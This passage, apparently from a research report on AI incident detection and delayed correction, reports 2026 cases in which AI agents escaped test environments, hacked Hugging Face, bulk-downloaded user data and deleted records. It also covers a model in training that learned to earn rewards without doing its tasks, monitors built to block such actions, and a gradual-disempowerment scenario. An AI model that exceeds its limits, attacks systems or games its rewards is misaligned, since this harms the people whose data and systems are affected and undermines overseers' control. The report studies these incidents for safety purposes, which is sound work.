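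An outside company, Hugging Face, also helped by catching the agents in its own systems and telling the public. After a separate alert, OpenAI disclosed that it was responsible. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare case. At least five other break-ins came to light because companies looked again after one well-monitored victim made an attack public. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, or OpenAI less open, Anthropic might not have started its search when it did.

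This kind of delay lasts until somebody decides to look, so it fits neither part of the open-errors formula. It doesn't shrink when developers release faster, and its length isn't set by a natural process such as the growth of a cancer. Developers can shorten it without slowing down, and both companies have tried to. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program now in place at Anthropic that checks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the kinds of misbehaviour the program recognises, that could reduce detection lag to seconds.

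Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions at Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built its monitors after studying the incidents, so new kinds of fault will be a harder test.

### Faults missing from the table

A table of discovered faults leaves out those that nobody has found, so it understates how long faults take to detect. The bias is especially strong for agents, because the table's earliest break-in dates from January 2026. A similar fault that takes two years to notice could not appear in the table yet.

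This bias could be large. Suppose that faults have started at a steady rate for ten months, that each has the same chance of being found in every month, and that the average fault takes a year to find. Only about a third of them would have been found by now, after an average of a little under three months. Someone who looked only at these known cases would conclude that developers were finding faults about four times as fast as they really were.

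The table also leaves out faults that developers catch so early that they never report them publicly. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic saw a model in training learn to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Companies probably catch many smaller faults within hours, so the typical lag may be shorter than the table shows. But the faults that go unfixed longest are the most likely to be missing from the table, and they can do far more than their share of the damage.

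Some developers also publish more than others. Anthropic's four cases are public because it searched for and reported them. A company that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for any.

### What developers could undo

Developers' ability to reverse a fault depended mostly on whether they still controlled the model. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, covers how AI developers should respond to dangers they discover after release, with measures ranging from restricting particular users or uses to shutting a model down. Its central advice is that developers should keep control of access to the model. It also recommends that they prepare a team in advance and make sure customers accept such corrections. The paper assumes that the danger emerges once customers have the model, but in the 2026 break-ins the developers were still running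 the models themselves, so they could stop the models without consulting customers.

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it ran the model on servers it controlled and still had the earlier version. It could not reverse anything people had done on the model's advice in the meantime. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but it could not undo the exposure of the private code the agents had copied. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and stopping the test did not restore the deleted records.

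Even a developer with full control over its models can find it hard to shut them all down. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack had stopped. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

Users can also make a model hard to withdraw. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many users protested and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Removing GPT-4o was technically as easy as the April rollback, but the update withdrawn in April was only a few days old, while people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months. OpenAI had said in May that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. This reliance is entrenchment in Collingridge's sense, and it developed in little more than a year.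 OpenAI would have faced the same protest if it had withdrawn the model because of a slow harm that few users could see.

A developer that has published a model's weights can issue a corrected version but can't recall the faulty one. OpenAI expects openly released models to match the abilities of its Hugging Face agents soon. If such a model had the same fault, its developer couldn't restrict access to it as OpenAI did.

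Open weights can also help people respond to an attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that commercial providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers. The investigators instead reconstructed the attack with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so Z.ai couldn't refuse them.

| What the developer released | What it can take back | What remains |
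|---|---|---|
| An update to a model on its own servers | The update, in about a day | Effects of what people did in the meantime |
| A hosted model that people have come to rely on | The model, if the developer can withstand protests | Habits and products built around it |
| A model's weights | Nothing | Every copy that people have kept |

Reversing a fault is also easier than removing its cause. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because its models had been told they had no internet access. It later concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and too willing to do harm to finish a task. In a simulation of one incident, the model responsible, Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models still took such actions about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic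 found no single cause. It could stop the tests in a day, but after months of further work it had only made the behaviour less common.

### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

Anthropic had stopped some of its work before any of these break-ins came to light. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but people had to decide each case, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of them and reinstated each of those only after repairing it.

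The open-errors formula leaves out this kind of backlog. The freeze on new arrivals gave the checkers time to catch up. To estimate what the faulty tasks could have done, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the flaws, so the experiment shows what kind of damage they can cause but not how much the freeze prevented.

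The freeze did not prevent the break-ins that Anthropic found in July, because the company had largely overlooked tests run with outside partners in its security work that spring. After finding the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk training for several weeks. It had resumed most of this work by 31 August.

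On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the Hugging Face attack and delayed its most advanced training runs. In September it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The second pause suggests the first had not fixed the problem, although this time OpenAI caught the agent during training.

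Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic wants lawful, verifiable coordination across the industry, so that companies don't cut corners to keep up with one another. It distinguishes this from one company choosing safety over speed. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

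Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied that a general slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI give his view some support, since both companies stopped valuable work without an industry-wide agreement. But a company that pauses alone bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face, so it has reason to restart too soon.

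OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Waiting long enough to connect that discovery with what a team had seen in May might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A slower schedule would have helped less with Anthropic's cases, which stayed hidden because nobody had searched the records. The proposal for independent evaluators addresses that problem more directly, provided they can choose which records to search.

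## Whether diffuse social harms can be found and traced sooner

An evaluator who searches an AI company's records for break-ins knows what a break-in looks like, and each record shows which model was responsible. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly across many people, or over so many years, that no single case reveals its cause. Someone has to notice that something has got worse across a whole population and then work out which change caused it (attribution).

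Staged release works badly against diffuse harm. The harm may appear years after the release, when many other things have changed too. If nearly everyone adopted the technology at once, there is no unexposed group to compare them with. As Woodhouse complained, nobody has the job of watching the combined effect.

Simultaneous changes are a problem even with excellent data. Suppose a town's children get smartphones and an earlier school day in the same month, and then start sleeping badly. More data from that town can't show which change was to blame, but data from towns that made only one of the changes could. In general, if two changes spread with a correlation of ρ across places or jobs, the amount of data needed to estimate the effect of either one rises by a factor of

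1 / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.3, at 0.9 it is about 5, and at 0.99 it is about 50. If the two changes always occur together, no amount of data is enough.

### Five years of Vioxx

The best measurements of diffuse harm come from drug safety, because manufacturers run controlled trials and health services record prescriptions and illnesses. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller Vioxx on 21 May 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004), an article by the cardiologist Eric Topol.

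In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* to the US Senate, David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, estimated the toll at about 100,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He thought 30 to 40 per cent of the victims had probably died, and cited Topol's estimate of up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes.

Even a toll of that size was hard to see. Graham's figure works out at a little under 19,000 cases a year. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) reports that American hospitals admit almost a million heart attack patients a year, so Vioxx added about 2 per cent. Individual doctors had even less chance of noticing. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug, patients taking Vioxx had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on a placebo.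 A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra event about every three years.

Researchers could have found Vioxx's cardiovascular risks much sooner by combining existing evidence. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been* reports that Joseph Ross and his colleagues analysed 30 placebo-controlled trials obtained through litigation. They concluded that the risk could have been identified nearly four years before the drug was withdrawn. If it had been withdrawn then, Vioxx would have been on sale for about a year and a half instead of more than five years.

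Active surveillance, in which investigators search health records routinely instead of waiting for doctors to report problems, might also have helped. Brownstein and colleagues think that monitoring the whole population might have helped to confirm the suspected link and supported an earlier withdrawal. The rates in Merck's trial allow a rough estimate of how long such a search would take. Let r₁ be the yearly rate of events with the drug and r₀ the rate without it. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

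13 × (r₁ + r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)² patient-years

With rates of 0.015 and 0.0078, that comes to about 5,700. A health service with records of 10,000 Vioxx users and 10,000 similar non-users would need about seven months, and one with 100,000 of each would need three weeks. For a harm this large, collecting enough cases could take only a small part of five years.

That estimate assumes that the risk starts with the first pill. Merck's published trial report stated that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, in which case no amount of data could have revealed it sooner. The journal withdrew that statement in 2006, after an error in the analysis came to light.

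The estimate also assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the drug. If people who take a painkiller are already 5 per cent more likely to have a heart attack, a harmless painkiller will seem to raise the risk by 5 per cent. Ten times as many records would make that figure more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Bias of this size couldn't produce a near-doubling of risk like the one in Merck's trial, but it could easily hide or imitate a small effect. Across a whole country, even a 5 per cent increase in heart attacks would be a very large harm.

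Merck relied on this weakness. Several studies of patient records, one covering 1.4 million people, pointed to a danger, and each time Merck replied that only a randomised trial could settle the question. A randomised trial removes the bias because chance decides who gets the drug. But *Failing the Public Health* objects that Merck did not start a suitable trial and the FDA did not ask for one, so the demand for better evidence became a reason not to act.

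### Whether faster drug review let more harm through

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for accepting review deadlines. Reviews then became faster, which allowed researchers to study whether safety suffered.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs by when the FDA approved them. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, they found that companies later had to withdraw drugs, or add serious warnings to them, four to five times as often if the FDA had approved them in the two months before its deadline. Vioxx was one of the drugs approved just before the deadline. The comparison group included drugs approved faster as well as drugs that missed the deadline, so the result suggests that officials make mistakes when they rush to finish. It is little evidence about whether quick reviews are dangerous in general.

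KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter's original study found safety problems in 14 per cent of drugs approved near the deadline and 3 per cent of others. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter admitted omitting four or five serious warnings, though he said the FDA had missed many too. In his revision, the rate for the 226 other drugs rose to 5 per cent, or about 11 drugs. The link to deadlines remained, but with so few cases, a handful of errors can noticeably change the result.

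Two economic studies disagreed on whether shorter FDA reviews were linked to less safe drugs. Mary Olson, in *The Risk We Bear* (2008), found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008), found no significant link after allowing for other features of the drugs, such as novelty. The FDA gives priority to drugs that offer something new, and doctors know less about the side effects of new kinds of drug. If a study doesn't fully allow for novelty, some of the harm novelty causes will therefore appear to be an effect of speed.

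In 2012, Carpenter and three colleagues again linked time pressure to safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged that analysis. Researchers were still arguing 20 years after the law changed, even though every drug had a known approval date and there was a national system for reporting side effects. The evidence that deadline rushes do harm is suggestive, and the evidence that fast review itself does harm is weaker.

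### When stronger correction makes things worse

When information arrives late, people who respond more forcefully can make a problem worse. Let x be how far something, such as the amount of pollution or the number of people in a trade, is above or below the desired level. Suppose that people remove a fraction k of the deviation each day, but that their figures are τ days old. Then

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

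At the limit of stability, x swings up and down for ever without growing or shrinking, so it follows a wave such as sin ωt. Its rate of change is ω cos ωt. If the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2, the right-hand side becomes k cos ωt. The two sides then match if ω = k, which puts the limit at

kτ = π/2

The swings die away below that limit and grow above it. With a delay of 30 days, people can safely correct at most about 5 per cent of the deviation per day. To avoid overshooting at all, they must keep kτ below about 0.37, which allows only 1.2 per cent per day.

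The table starts with a deviation of 100 that has already lasted more than 30 days.

| Correction per day | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 45 | 28 |
| 3% | 10 | −40 | −20 |
| 10% | −200 | −50 | 550 |

People who correct 10 per cent a day eliminate the deviation of 100 by day 10. But their figures still show it until day 30, so they keep removing 10 a day and create a deviation twice as large in the opposite direction. By day 90, their attempts to correct that have made the deviation more than five times its original size.

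If the figures were only five days old, the same 10 per cent correction would overshoot a little and then settle. Faster measurement therefore allows stronger correction. An organisation that makes decisions faster without getting information sooner can make a stable process unstable. For a harm that takes 20 years to show, the limit for stable correction is about 8 per cent of the deviation per year.

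The model describes people who react only to the latest figures. Someone who keeps track of what they have already done, and waits for it to take effect, can correct much more without overshooting. But they have to know how much effect their actions will have, which requires knowing what causes what. The limit also doesn't apply to a single decision to stop, such as withdrawing a drug.

### Whether AI is taking young people's first jobs

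Economists can now measure one possible diffuse harm from AI almost as it happens. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

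This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and overall employment hasn't fallen. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. These patterns fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

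Their own checks show that the result depends heavily on what the comparison adjusts for. The figures below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| Differences between occupations that the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| Remote work, degrees and sensitivity to interest rates | 8 points |

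The last figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the unadjusted one. It is also unclear whether economists should adjust for education. Adjusting removes harm wrongly attributed to AI if something else has hurt graduates' prospects, but it removes part of AI's real effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

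In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The share of new hires going to junior workers fell in occupations more exposed to AI and in those better suited to working from home. When they estimated the two effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Their explanation is that beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, so companies prefer people who already know the job.

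The two changes affected largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank high on both measures, and electricians and cleaners rank low. The rank correlation between the measures is 0.77. If this is treated as an ordinary correlation, economists need about two and a half times as much data to separate the effects as they would if the changes were unrelated. That is easy with hundreds of millions of records, provided the measures of exposure are good. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations in which the AI measure contained errors, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result.

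The timing also favours remote work over AI as the explanation for the decline in junior hiring. The economist David Deming points out, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. But he suggests that remote work may have prepared the way for AI by breaking office jobs into tasks that a machine could read. If so, the two explanations are compatible, and no study could sensibly split the decline between them.

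Brynjolfsson and colleagues included Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work among their controls, and most of the gap remained. Differences between the studies could explain this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. Their data also stop in 2025, whereas the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment in general.

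Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the harm in unemployment figures instead, using national survey data for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant rise either. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects. It doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from employment in the exposed occupation but still counts as employed.

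Results from other countries are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by 14 per cent since 2022, according to the ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 per cent. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member states. From 2022 to 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for young people and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for people aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional fall for the older group. Eurofound classified occupations by their actual rather than potential use of AI.

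In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs less exposed to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives six-month hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 before November 2022 and before August 2026. The rate fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI might replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on the study, said that when hiring declines across the whole economy, it is hard to say what AI has done to particular jobs. Mehdi and Frenette name the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States as other possible causes.

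Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs can also understate the harm in ways that more data won't fix. If AI reduces hiring equally in both kinds of job, for instance because companies postpone recruitment until they know what AI can do, the comparison shows no effect. If graduates who can't find exposed jobs compete for unexposed ones, they may push out other young people, and the comparison again understates the harm.

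Brynjolfsson and colleagues published payroll data up to June on 12 August, a lag of about six weeks, and they promise monthly updates in their research summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Economists have disagreed about the cause for much longer, and the remedy depends on it. Lambert and Schindler argue that if remote work is the problem, companies could solve it by learning to supervise and train beginners better, whereas if AI is the problem, more drastic policies would be needed. Until economists settle the cause, officials know that something may be wrong but not which change to undo.

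Young people can't wait for the answer before choosing a career. A student who avoids computing because of this year's hiring figures will affect the supply of graduates about four years later. With that delay, student responses become unstable if they exceed about 39 per cent of the imbalance per year. They could then turn a surplus of young programmers into a shortage and back into a surplus, whether or not AI caused the first surplus.

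### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Researchers know less about whether people are coming to depend on chatbots for company and comfort. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's definition of attachment and on the software used to detect it in conversations, and outsiders can't check either without the company's records.

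In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the team didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show how participants would have fared without one.

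Other experiments suggest benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Both sets of results could be true, because a chatbot might ease loneliness in the short term but leave someone with fewer friends after several years. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can detect only the first effect. By the time a longer one finished, users could no longer get the model it tested, and people without a chatbot habit might be hard to find for comparison. The protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o showed how quickly some users become attached to a model, but not whether the attachment harms them.

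### What better monitoring can shorten

The delay before anyone acts on a diffuse harm has several parts, and better monitoring helps with some much more than others.

| Part of the delay | Vioxx | AI and young workers | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm has to occur | Soon after treatment began, or after 18 months at most by Merck's account | Unknown | Earlier signs, such as hiring instead of total employment |
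| Someone has to collect enough cases | Weeks or months, with good records | About six weeks | Larger and faster records |
| Someone has to rule out other causes | Years | Still in dispute after almost four years | Comparison groups chosen in advance |
| Someone has to act | Overlapped with the dispute over causes | Depends on the cause | Clear responsibility for deciding |

More data mainly shortens the second part, which was already the easiest. The third part has the most room for improvement, but only if people plan before a technology spreads. For example, an education authority could introduce a chatbot in 50 randomly chosen schools and in another 50 a year later. During that year, it could compare similar pupils with and without the chatbot. The drawback is that half the schools wait a year for something that may be useful. The comparison would also miss harms that take longer than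 a year to appear and those that Gans argues arise only when everyone has adopted the technology.

Once everyone has adopted a technology, researchers have to compare those who happened to start early with those who happened to start late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't is promising but difficult. Companies that chose to adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer beginners anyway. Other companies may change their hiring because they expect to adopt AI soon, which makes them unsuitable as a comparison group.

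Closer monitoring also raises more false alarms. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 social trends each month, ten of which reflect real harms. If it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each harm and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each of the other trends, it will get about 58 alarms, of which only eight are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about one false alarm and the same eight real ones, but would require a little over twice as much data on each trend. Waiting for the extra data is usually worthwhile, because an agency that responded to all 58 alarms would spend most of its effort on problems that don't exist.

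Monitoring cannot make a slow disease or a slow loss of friendships happen sooner. Researchers can sometimes use an early sign, as doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes, but they first have to learn that the sign predicts the harm. For a new kind of harm, that means waiting at least once for the harm itself to develop.

### Institutions that lose the power to correct

Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose that ability through incremental progress in AI, even without a sudden takeover, a single great breakthrough or an openly hostile AI system.

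The argument begins with institutions' dependence on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore strike, resign, buy elsewhere or refuse to cooperate when institutions don't serve them, and these threats support the formal powers of voters and courts. If AI systems do more of the work, institutions need people less and the threats weaken. A loss of influence in one area then leads to losses in others. Companies that earn most of their income without employees can spend it on shaping laws and public opinion, which may make it easier to replace more people.

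Each step could look like an improvement to whoever takes it. A government that uses AI to answer complaints may answer them faster and more cheaply, and no single replacement would remove the public's influence. The damage would be diffuse and especially awkward, because it would weaken the unions, newspapers, regulators and courts that usually find and repair other harms. Suppose errors arrive at a steady rate but institutions become 5 per cent slower at repairing them every year. The number of open errors would double in about 14 years, though nobody would see much difference from one year to the next.

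*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research and data collection, international coordination, regulation, and limits on how fast AI gains influence. Its case for slowing adoption is stronger than the ones based on individual harms, because people can withdraw a drug once they discover it is harmful, but they may be unable to regain their influence by the time they discover they have lost it.

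*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether the scenario is consistent. Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has also described AI catastrophe as a gradual accumulation of damage, assume that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose control. But AI companies depend on chip factories, power stations, investors and stable governments, so a society that was losing its ability to correct mistakes might also lose its ability to keep improving AI. This dependence would slow AI only after a good deal had broken down, and it would no longer do so if AI systems could run the factories and power stations themselves.

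AI might also help the people who look for harm. Anthropic used Claude to review millions of records, more than any human team could have read, and a small newspaper or a citizens' group could do something similar with a government's accounts. That would help only if the AI system worked for the investigators rather than for whoever they were investigating, and if officials still had reasons to respond to the findings.

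Employment data so far give little support to the premise that institutions have stopped needing people, since even the economists who report the gap for young workers find no widespread displacement. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI can do far more than it does now, so stable employment in 2026 can't refute their argument. Researchers could test it better by measuring correction directly, for example how long regulators take to act on a confirmed complaint, how often courts rule against governments and large companies, and how often those rulings change what the losing side does. The argument would gain support if those measures got worse as institutions relied more on AI, though researchers would again have to show that AI was the cause.
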